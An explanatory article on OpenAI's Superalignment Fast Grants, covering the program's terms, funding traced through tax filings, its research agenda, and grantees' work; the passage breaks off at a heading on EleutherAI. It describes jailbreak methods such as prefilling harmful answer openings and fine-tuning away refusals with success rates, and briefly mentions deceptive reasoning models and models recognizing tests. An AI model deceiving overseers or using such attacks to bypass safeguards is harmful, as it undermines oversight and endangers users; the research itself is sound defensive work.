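# OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

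## What did the program offer, and who was behind it?

The Superalignment Fast Grants were a $10 million program to pay researchers outside OpenAI for work on aligning AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced the program on 14 December 2023 together with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. University labs, nonprofits, individual researchers and graduate students could apply.

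Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's word for the same task when the system is much more capable than the people overseeing it. The Fast Grants came from OpenAI's Superalignment research team, which the company set up in July 2023 and dissolved in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants.

### The problem the money was for

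In 2023 developers aligned models such as GPT-4 largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will approve of. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the procedure depends on human judgments, the reward model isn't trained to penalize errors of a kind that people consistently miss.

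Collin Burns, a researcher on the Superalignment team, said in a conference talk a few days before the launch that people miss little when they check simple work. His example in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, 2023) was code that multiplies two by two and prints four. Anyone who reads code can see whether the model did what the user wanted. OpenAI's announcement of the grants, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gave the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Burns explained that a human reviewer cannot tell whether such code follows the instructions or is safe to run. The reviewer can ask the model what the code does but cannot check that the answer is true. RLHF requires someone to judge outputs as good or bad, and nobody can do that reliably for such code.

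OpenAI varied in how confidently it predicted that RLHF would fail. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* stated that the company's current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". By December, OpenAI was writing that they "may no longer be sufficient", and Burns called the matter unclear. The softer claim is easier to defend because nobody had a superhuman model to test it on. Burns named this as the field's main difficulty, because researchers had to find experiments on existing models that resembled a problem they expected to face later.

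In the July post, OpenAI also said that Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the Superalignment team. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. It planned to first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at the job as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to run it at scale.

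OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to July 2023 to this work, to be spent over four years. The pledge did not cover compute it bought later. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the company never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or small amounts at first and most of the total at the end. Fortune's sources said the team never got anything close to the full amount.

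OpenAI reserved the compute for its own staff and intended the grants to bring more people into the field. In July, it had told job applicants that superintelligence alignment was "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and that experts who had never worked on it would be critical to solving it. OpenAI used the grants to make the same case to researchers who wanted to stay in their current positions. Burns told the conference audience that experiments like the team's did not need a huge amount of compute, so academics could run them, and that the field lacked researchers more than ideas.

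In its announcement, OpenAI called steering superhuman AI one of the most important unsolved technical problems in the world and wrote that the problem offered "lots of low-hanging fruit". Such an important problem could still have easy advances left if few people had worked on it, and OpenAI did describe alignment as a young field. But the claim about low-hanging fruit was a forecast about research that nobody had yet done, and OpenAI was recruiting people to do it.

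### The terms

Grants for labs, nonprofits and individuals ran from $100,000 to $2 million, so $10 million would cover between five and a hundred of them. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was actively looking for people new to the subject. It named weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight as its main interests but was open to others.

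OpenAI's application page, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, had the same title as the announcement and set a deadline of 18 February 2024, a little over nine weeks after the launch. In *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*, OpenAI asked for a short main application describing the applicant's background, the concrete plan of work and its importance for alignment. Applicants could put longer material in an attachment and could join more than one application.

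OpenAI promised to reply by 17 March 2024, four weeks after the deadline. A successful applicant would then receive preliminary approval, confirm some details, wait for OpenAI's final checks and sign a grant agreement. OpenAI aimed to finish all of this and transfer the money within one month of preliminary approval, according to its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*. On that timetable, grantees would have their funds by about mid-April, a month before the team ceased to exist.

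Larger projects could run for several years. Applicants for these had to break down the budget by year and give dates for milestones, and OpenAI reserved the option to pay in annual installments after what it called a lightweight review of progress.

In return, grantees only had to send OpenAI a brief email every quarter, submit a write-up of their research at the end, and make their results public. The write-up would usually be the paper or papers they had written. OpenAI offered them places in a Slack group (a shared online chat) with other grant winners, OpenAI researchers and alignment researchers from elsewhere. It also planned office hours where grantees could discuss their work with its staff.

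The strictest financial condition was a limit on indirect costs, the part of a professor's grant that the university usually keeps for overhead such as buildings and administration. OpenAI capped these at 10% of the direct costs, which pay for the research itself, so a university could keep at most one eleventh of the total grant. On a grant of $950,000, that would be about $86,000, leaving about $864,000 for the research. Large American research universities often charge the federal government 50% or more of direct costs. At a flat 50%, overhead would take about $317,000 of the same grant.

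OpenAI expected to give most of the money for universities as "gifts", which in university usage normally carry fewer conditions than research contracts. Under a research contract, the sponsor may specify what the researchers must deliver. OpenAI published a template agreement but told applicants that the terms for universities would differ.

### The fellowship

Graduate students could apply for a separate award, the OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship. It provided $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research. OpenAI hoped to pay the compute money directly to students rather than through their universities, so that the students could decide how to use it. This arrangement is unusual because doctoral students in machine learning commonly depend on a supervisor's grants for their computing. A student with $75,000 to spend can pursue a project that the supervisor would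 not have paid for.

OpenAI wrote that it hoped to continue the fellowship after the first year if things went well. Students who needed more, for example for extra compute, could apply for an ordinary grant.

### The name, the prizes and the staff

Leike said the program was inspired by Fast Grants, a scheme that Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, helped start in 2020 to fund research on Covid-19. That scheme promised scientists a decision within 48 hours. OpenAI's four-week turnaround was slower, but still faster than that of public research funders, which commonly take months.

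In the December talk, only days before the program was announced, Burns promised $7 million in grants and, separately, more than $2 million in prizes over the following year for the best work building on the team's first paper. The team published that paper, which OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) summarizes, on the day it announced the grants. According to a note on the talk's transcript, OpenAI moved the prize money into the Fast Grants instead. The two sums add up to a little over $9 million, so the move accounts for most of the increase from $7 million to $10 million, but perhaps not all of it. Grants suit newcomers to a field better than prizes do, because the funder pays before the work is done and takes the risk that nothing comes of it.

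OpenAI credited 18 people in the announcement. The list begins with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, followed by Leike, Sherry Lachman and Aleksander Madry. The others are Sutskever, Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Nat McAleese, William Saunders, Chris Clark, Bobby Wu, Lisa Pan, Janine Korovesis, Elie Georges, Kayla Wood, Kendra Rimbach, Thomas Degry and Ruby Chen. OpenAI did not say what each person did or who would choose the winners.

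Aschenbrenner's words suggest a leading role in the program. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on the personal website For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner wrote of being "excited to have made this happen" and "very grateful to Eric Schmidt for the support". On Twitter the same day, Aschenbrenner argued for the program by saying that RLHF worked well for current models but that superhuman ones would present fundamentally new challenges.

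Some outsiders liked the grant format more than the research behind it. In *AI #43*, the newsletter writer thezvi thanked OpenAI for stepping up and for using a fast-grants system, hoped others would improve and expand the approach, and challenged Google and Anthropic to follow. In the same issue, thezvi called the team's first paper welcome but underwhelming and expressed "high skepticism" about the path OpenAI's alignment researchers were taking. These judgments are compatible, since a grant program open to many ideas may be worth having even if its sponsor's favorite idea turns out badly.

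### How much of the money was Schmidt's?

OpenAI never published how much of the funding came from Schmidt. It described the program as a partnership with him. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* reproduced the launch post on social media, which used the phrase "together with". Best of AI, summarizing a TechCrunch article, said Schmidt contributed "a portion" of the funding.

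The only public estimate of how the funding was split comes from an unsourced comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. Under Yadav's post about the grants, the commenter wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, and that OpenAI handled the publicity and administration.

OpenAI's tax filings provide some support for this figure. The OpenAI nonprofit, the charity that controls the company, reported contributions of $5,023,159 in its public tax return for 2023 (Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*), up from $1,611 the year before. The program was announced in 2023, and the contributions that year equaled almost exactly half its cost.

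The nonprofit answered "No" to the form's question about gifts from related organizations, which suggests that the money came from an outside donor rather than OpenAI's own business. The nonprofit paid for the grants, according to its return for the following year. Its secretary and treasurer, Chris Clark, was one of the 18 people OpenAI credited in the announcement.

None of this identifies Schmidt, and the public copy of the return has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of donors' details. Charities must report how much of their support came from private donors who each gave more than 2% of the total over five years. For the OpenAI nonprofit, that threshold was about $836,000. A personal gift of $5 million from Schmidt would have exceeded it by more than $4 million, but the nonprofit reported zero. It also reported no assets with donor restrictions at the end of 2023, although a gift earmarked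 for grants it had not yet paid would normally appear there.

Both entries have possible explanations. The 2% rule does not apply to gifts from publicly supported charities, including the sponsors of donor-advised funds, through which many wealthy people give. If Schmidt's money came that way, zero would be the correct entry. Schmidt may also have given it without a formal restriction, on the understanding that it would go to the grants. The alternative, that seven or more unrelated donors each gave less than the threshold in the same year to a charity that had received almost nothing the year before, seems much less likely. Schmidt probably supplied about half of the $10 million, but the evidence for this is an amount and a date, and no public document names the donor.

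The nonprofit held $20.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, enough to cover the other half. Even so, the program was much larger than its grantmaking that year, when it paid $2.6 million in grants, none of them labeled as Superalignment grants.

Schmidt also had money in the AI business. On 29 February 2024, eleven days after applications to the Fast Grants closed, Fortune (2024) reported that he was backing Synth Labs, a start-up that builds tools to evaluate and align AI models automatically. His own biography lists him as chairman of SandboxAQ, which sells AI software, since 2022. The sharpest criticism came later, when Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* accused him of warning about AI while promoting his own defense start-up. It made a similar charge against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that both men talked up a danger and sold the solution.

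Of these interests, Synth Labs is the closest to the subject of the grants. A company that sells alignment tools can benefit from alignment research that someone else has paid for. But the Fast Grants required grantees to publish, so competitors could read the same results, which leaves Schmidt's company with no obvious advantage. Schmidt has also continued to fund the field through Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024. It later started an AI safety program that awarded more than $10 million to 27 research projects, about as much as OpenAI and Schmidt together set aside for the Fast Grants.

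## What research did the call ask for?

OpenAI took the main research directions in its call from its Superalignment team's plan. In July 2023, OpenAI had divided aligning an automated researcher into three parts: training it, validating the result and stress-testing the whole procedure. Scalable oversight and generalization were part of the training, while interpretability and robustness were part of the validation. For the stress test, the team meant to train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its methods detected them. The call directed grantees to parts of this plan, so the value of their work depended partly on whether the plan was sound.

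### Weak-to-strong generalization

People will be weak supervisors of superhuman models, so OpenAI asked whether researchers could understand and control how a strong model generalizes from weak supervision. Burns and colleagues wrote in the summary of their paper on the subject that OpenAI was especially excited to fund this direction.

Nobody could run the real experiment in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task using correct answers, which made it mediocre at that task. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels alone. For comparison, they separately trained the larger model on correct answers. The score from that training serves as a ceiling because it shows what the larger model can do with good supervision.

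Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the small supervisor model scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a value of 0.75. A value of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the flawed labels did not lower its score. The measure is unreliable when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor's score, because with a gap of only two points, one point of noise in the student's score changes the result by 0.5.

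A student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and do no better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model has already learned a lot about many tasks from its original training text. The labels may only need to indicate which task it should do.

They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of ten million. On 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, plain training on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half. Results were weaker on chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best move. Students recovered over 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, and larger students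 recovered less than smaller ones. In reward modeling, where the model predicts which ChatGPT answer a person preferred, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The reward-modeling result is the most worrying because it comes from the step of RLHF that learns from human judgment, and the team expected that step to fail.

Burns and colleagues found ways to improve each result, but none worked in every setting. For the language tasks, they added a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students.

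The confidence term seems to work by discouraging the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Without it, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the size gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data ended.

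Training a chain of increasingly large models, each labeling data for the next, helped in chess but helped little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. In reward modeling, the best combination of methods recovered 30–40% of the performance gap, but it required stopping the training at the ideal moment. Finding that moment requires the correct answers, which researchers would not have for superhuman work.

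Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. GPT-4's training text also contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman skills. To test the second concern, they used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train a vision model whose original training had used no labels. The vision model still did much better than AlexNet, which is some reassurance, though classifying pictures is not a superhuman skill.

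The paper left much for grantees to study. For example, they could have third-graders supervise a current model and see whether the pattern of results holds. They could also train a chatbot against a weakly supervised reward model, since a reward model that does well on a fixed test may fail once another model is trained to maximize its scores.

Theorists have since clarified why the method works and what limits it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traced the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to overtraining on its labels. It also proved that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This fits the experiments, in which students improved when they copied less. Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that this area suits automated research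 because researchers can measure progress by the performance gap recovered.

### Interpretability

OpenAI asked how researchers could understand a model's internals and whether they could use that understanding to build a lie detector for AI. To establish a lie, a detector would have to find an internal signal for whether the model treats a statement as true, and then show that the output contradicts it. Checking the model's answers against the facts would not be enough, because a model that repeats a common myth from its training text may be wrong without being dishonest.

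Such a signal is easy to confuse with others. *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions* distinguishes three reasons a model might give an answer: it took the answer to be correct, it modeled the user as believing it, or the answer would please the user. On easy questions, all three usually lead to the same answer, so a detector built from those questions may track the wrong one. They lead to different answers where people are mistaken, but in those cases researchers have no reliable labels to test the detector on.

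In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When they trained the probe on correct answers, it averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, compared with 82% for retraining the whole model. When they first trained the model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels, the probe's accuracy rose to 78%. Training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from inside the model. But the researchers still needed correct answers to train the probe, and finding a way to do without them would have made a good grant project.

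A lie detector also has to keep working once developers train against it. Penalizing a model for the lies the detector catches may make it honest, or may only teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. Researchers later got honest models this way, but under specific conditions that included a highly accurate detector.

By 2026, developers were using interpretability for narrower purposes. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test harder to trust. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how much this mattered. The company removed a dataset that had encouraged test recognition, and the final model recognized tests less often and behaved better. Leike's best guess was that test recognition explained little of the recent improvement in Anthropic's models, though he could not say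 whether this was true of other companies' models.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers can also try to improve the supervision itself, rather than relying on a strong model to generalize beyond bad supervision. In scalable oversight, an AI system helps a person evaluate another system's work, for instance by pointing out its flaws. In a LessWrong discussion of the team's plan, Leike described the test such a method has to pass, which is whether a smart AI could slip malicious code past a motivated human reviewer helped by a similarly smart AI.

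The team's main study of this kind, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), appeared in June 2024, a month after OpenAI dissolved the team. The researchers trained a GPT-4-based model, CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that other critiques of the same code could be rated on whether they caught an inserted bug. The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, then trained CriticGPT against it.

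Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not fully comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, although picking out suspicious answers is part of what a reviewer wants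 from such a tool.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors helped mainly by removing its mistakes.

The code snippets in the study were much shorter than the million lines of code in OpenAI's announcement. McAleese and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that better reviews lead to a better model, though they noted that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. A grantee with enough compute could have tested the assumption by training one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, then comparing the two.

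Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard for telling good work from bad, and made little progress. The team's best guess was that reasoning did not help with the fuzzy tasks it had labels for, so its techniques could not help much.

### The rest of the list

OpenAI also named honesty, chain-of-thought faithfulness, adversarial robustness, and evaluations and testbeds. Honesty research studies whether a model reports what it internally treats as true, and it overlaps with the work on lie detectors. A project might give a model a reason to mislead a user about something it has been shown to get right, then measure how often it misleads them. Leike noted high rates of deception in OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, which came out after the call.

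Those models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The text is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Faithfulness has become more important since 2023, because a developer who reads the reasoning to catch bad behavior gains little if it leaves out what led to the answer.

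Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave properly when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A suitable project would be an automated search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Robustness still varies widely between developers. In July 2026, testers attacked four leading models in the same way. They could not defeat the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but needed less than $300 per model to get past those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

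Evaluations measure how a model behaves. Testbeds are controlled settings for trying out alignment methods, such as a model in which researchers have planted a hidden flaw. In January 2026, Leike called automated auditing the best metric available, "albeit very imperfect". In these audits, one AI system tries to get another to misbehave, for example by threatening it with shutdown, and a third judges the result. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months of 2025.

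### "A solvable machine learning problem"

On the application page, OpenAI called steering AI systems much smarter than people "a solvable machine learning problem". Zvi Mowshowitz had already disputed this kind of claim in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a response to the team's July 2023 plan. He welcomed the compute and the candor, but he thought alignment drew on many disciplines and doubted that the plan made the hard parts easier.

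The first objection was that an automated researcher that can do alignment research as well as a person can probably also do research on making AI more powerful. It would be a general intelligence, and its builders would have to align it before they could trust its help. Leike replied, and still held in 2026, that the first such system need not be superhuman. Human experts could read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

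Leike had also argued in 2022 that machine learning researchers would automate their own work whatever the alignment field did. Mowshowitz saw this as a reason for pessimism. Leike gave a more careful version of the argument in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), saying that he expected the machine learning field in general to automate the design and running of experiments, and wanted alignment researchers to focus on automating the choice of what to study.

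So far, automation has gone roughly in that order. By January 2026, according to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was writing almost all of the Anthropic alignment team's research code. It had also passed the team's brainstorming interview, but Leike still named research taste as a possible bottleneck. This supports his forecast about experiments but is less encouraging for the plan, because the part that was supposed to favor alignment over general AI progress has proved harder to automate.

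The two also disagreed about how easy it is to check work. Leike's case for the plan relied on evaluation being easier than generation, as when a reader judges a paper in far less time than it took to write. Mowshowitz pointed out that reviewers deciding whether to accept academic papers agreed only 77% of the time, which implies that at least one decision in eight is wrong. Evaluation might be easy in most cases and still fail in the few where a system is trying to deceive its reviewer. The CriticGPT results partly support both sides. AI help made reviewers more thorough, but contractors had also rated many answers with serious problems as flawless, and those answers came from a model far short of superhuman.

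Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, took a position between them in the LessWrong discussion. He doubted that debate and similar oversight methods would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but saw little sign yet that this was a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. Leike agreed that there had never been good reason to expect indefinite scaling, but he needed the methods to work only until AI systems could take over the research.

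Mowshowitz doubted that such a handover would work. If one system aligns a second, which aligns a third, errors may accumulate as in a game of telephone. In the chess experiment, passing labels through a chain of models gave better results than one large jump, which is evidence against this as a general rule. But the chain brought no improvement in reward modeling, the task closest to teaching a model what people want. Mowshowitz had also suggested that anyone pursuing the plan begin by getting a less capable system to align a more capable one. Burns and colleagues published an experiment of that kind five months later.

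By 2026, the case for calling alignment "solvable" had become stronger for existing models than for the superhuman ones the grants were about. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Leike agreed that simple interventions had worked well, but partly because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He called alignment an unsolved problem for models whose output people can no longer understand.

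The "machine learning" half of OpenAI's phrase is harder to defend, because better training methods cannot create political will. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination.

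## Who received the money, and what did they produce?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of winners. The best substitute is its nonprofit's 2024 tax filing (Form 990), which lists the American organizations that received more than $5,000 from the nonprofit that year, with the amount and purpose of each payment. The filing describes 14 of the 22 payments as a "Superalignment Research Grant", and those 14 went to 13 institutions.

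| Institution | Payment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
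| University of Michigan | $170,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| University of Michigan (separate payment) | $102,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

The total is about 49% of the $10 million OpenAI announced and 65% of everything the nonprofit gave away in 2024. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the total. The median payment was $215,000, and the largest was less than half of the $2 million maximum.

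Nearly all of this money went to universities. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for its open-source language models, received 5% and was the only recipient outside academia. OpenAI's nonprofit also funded other AI safety work that year, but it described those grants differently, so they are not in the table.

### The other half of the money

The return covers calendar year 2024. Sam Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, which may be why some grant databases date the payments to 2025.

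OpenAI may have paid the remaining $5.07 million, enough for 33 fellowships, through its business, which does not file a public return of this kind. The nonprofit reported no grants of more than $5,000 to individuals in the United States or to individuals or organizations abroad. Any independent researcher or foreign university that won a grant must therefore have received the money from another part of OpenAI or in another year. The same is true of any student OpenAI paid directly, as it hoped to do with the compute half of the fellowship.

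The nonprofit may have passed on an outside donor's half of the program while the company paid for the rest. This is consistent with the nonprofit's income, since its 2024 payments equal 98% of the contributions it received in 2023, the year OpenAI announced the program, but no document confirms this.

Later installments are another possibility, since OpenAI had reserved the right to pay for longer projects year by year. The nonprofit could afford them, with net assets of $14 million at the end of 2024, but its liabilities were only $617,000. Charities normally record a liability when they unconditionally promise future payments, so the nonprofit had probably not made such a promise for another $5 million. It could still have promised installments that depended on a review of progress, because charities usually don't record conditional promises until the grantee meets the condition.

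OpenAI may also have awarded less than it announced. The nonprofit's 2025 tax return could help settle this by showing whether it made more payments under the same label. In January 2026, the newest return on *Openai Inc*, ProPublica's page of the charity's filings, was for 2024. With the usual extension, the 2025 return was due in mid-November 2026.

### Matching names to payments

A charity does not have to name the researchers behind a university grant. At the University of Virginia, the recipient was probably Yu Meng, who works on training methods for language models. When Forbes put him on its 30 Under 30 Asia list for 2025, the university's engineering school mentioned a project of his "supported by a Superalignment Fast Grant". The nonprofit made only one such payment to Virginia, of $200,000. Meng said his group wanted to find training methods for superintelligent systems that are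 "both safe and beneficial".

Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda of Princeton thanked OpenAI for a Superalignment Fast Grant in a June 2024 paper. Their award may be the $420,000 in the table. The nonprofit listed Michigan twice, which suggests that it listed each award separately, but it may have combined several awards in other entries.

The fellows are harder to trace. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, the value of one fellowship, so OpenAI may have paid one student through each university. But these could also have been ordinary research grants, and the nonprofit described all 14 payments the same way.

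Papers are also hard to match to the program. An acknowledgment of a Fast Grant is good evidence of funding, but OpenAI did not mention crediting the program in its advice to applicants, so a paper without one may still have had some. Fourteen grants of this size would normally lead to dozens of papers, so the Princeton paper is one confirmed example and may not be typical of the rest.

### Princeton's work on shallow safety training

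Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get around the refusals with simple tricks. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that many of these tricks exploit the same weakness. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to the paper, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

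The reason this can go unnoticed is a matter of probability. The chance that a model writes a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(remaining tokens, given the first)

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is one. The model then passes an ordinary safety test because it never starts the harmful answer. But if an attacker can supply the first token, only the second factor matters, and training has not changed it.

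Qi and colleagues tested the idea on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, with no safety training, and an aligned version. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the answers, and counted only those with the worst possible score as harmful.

The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining usually continue to decline, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching the opening words.

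The researchers also compared the aligned and base models' predictions for each successive token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Qi and colleagues traced this to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to explain how to make a bomb and then refuse. In RLHF, once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could receive a low score.

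An attacker can easily write the start of a harmful answer and let the model continue it. Anyone can do this with an open model, and at the time Anthropic offered a similar feature for Claude. Aligned Llama produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

Further training can also remove the refusals quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained an aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the rate at which it complied with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

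#### Two repairs

To make the training deeper, the researchers wrote unnatural examples that begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They trained an already aligned Llama model on 256 of these, mixed with harmless requests so that it would stay useful.

| Attack on aligned Llama | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
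| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimized string of text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness: on a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, its win rate went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The most impressive results in the table are the least surprising, because the new examples taught the model to recover from harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, and the first two attacks supply openings of 5 and 40. The optimized string is a fairer test because the model had not trained on anything like it, and that attack still worked about half as often as before. Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might adapt to the new training.

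Their other fix was for companies that let customers train a model further on their own data. In ordinary training on harmful examples, the first few tokens change the model most, because the model assigns them the lowest probability. The researchers changed the training objective so that a token's effect weakens as the model becomes more likely to produce it than the original aligned model was. They made this limit strong for the first five tokens and weak for later ones, so a customer could still teach the model new content but could not easily change how it begins its answers.

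Ordinary training on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers to 88.9%, compared with 4.6% with the brake. The model with the brake still learned legitimate tasks nearly as well, although its accuracy on school math problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This protection works only where the company runs the training, because someone who has downloaded an open model can use the ordinary objective.

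#### How much did the grant matter?

Much of the research was probably under way before the grant arrived. OpenAI planned for grantees to receive their funds by about mid-April 2024, and the paper appeared in June. It also continued earlier work by Qi, Henderson, Mittal and others, who had shown in 2023 that further training can undo a model's safety training. The acknowledgement is therefore evidence that the money reached a researcher, but not that the research would not have been done without it.

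The researchers also used computing clusters at Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Qi had a Princeton fellowship. Two senior members, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson, acknowledged grants from other funders. Each experiment ran on a single machine with four GPUs, the chips used to train AI. The grant may have given Qi and Panda time to finish the paper or start the next one, but the paper doesn't show how much the grant contributed compared with the other support.

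The subject also differed from the problem OpenAI described when it announced the program, which was how to judge work beyond human understanding. A person can easily recognize bomb-making instructions as harmful. The study belongs under adversarial robustness, one of the secondary topics in the call. The finding still matters for more capable models, because better supervision helps little if training on it changes only the first words of an answer.

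#### What later researchers found

Other groups have since taken up the idea of depth. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model can still have information about harm deep into a harmful answer, even though that information does not stop it from continuing. This complicates the idea that a model stops recognizing harm after its opening words. Chat models are trained with a marker that opens each of their turns. The researchers inserted this marker partway through a harmful answer and examined the model's internal activity there. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer as the answer went on. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer.

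*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a different training method, which presents examples in a planned order, and used depth as one measure of success. It compared this method with direct preference optimization, a common technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the new one. The new method also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the start of an answer. Neither result depended on the unnatural examples that Qi and colleagues had written, so there seems to be more than one way to make safety training deeper.

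### EleutherAI's weak-to-strong experiments

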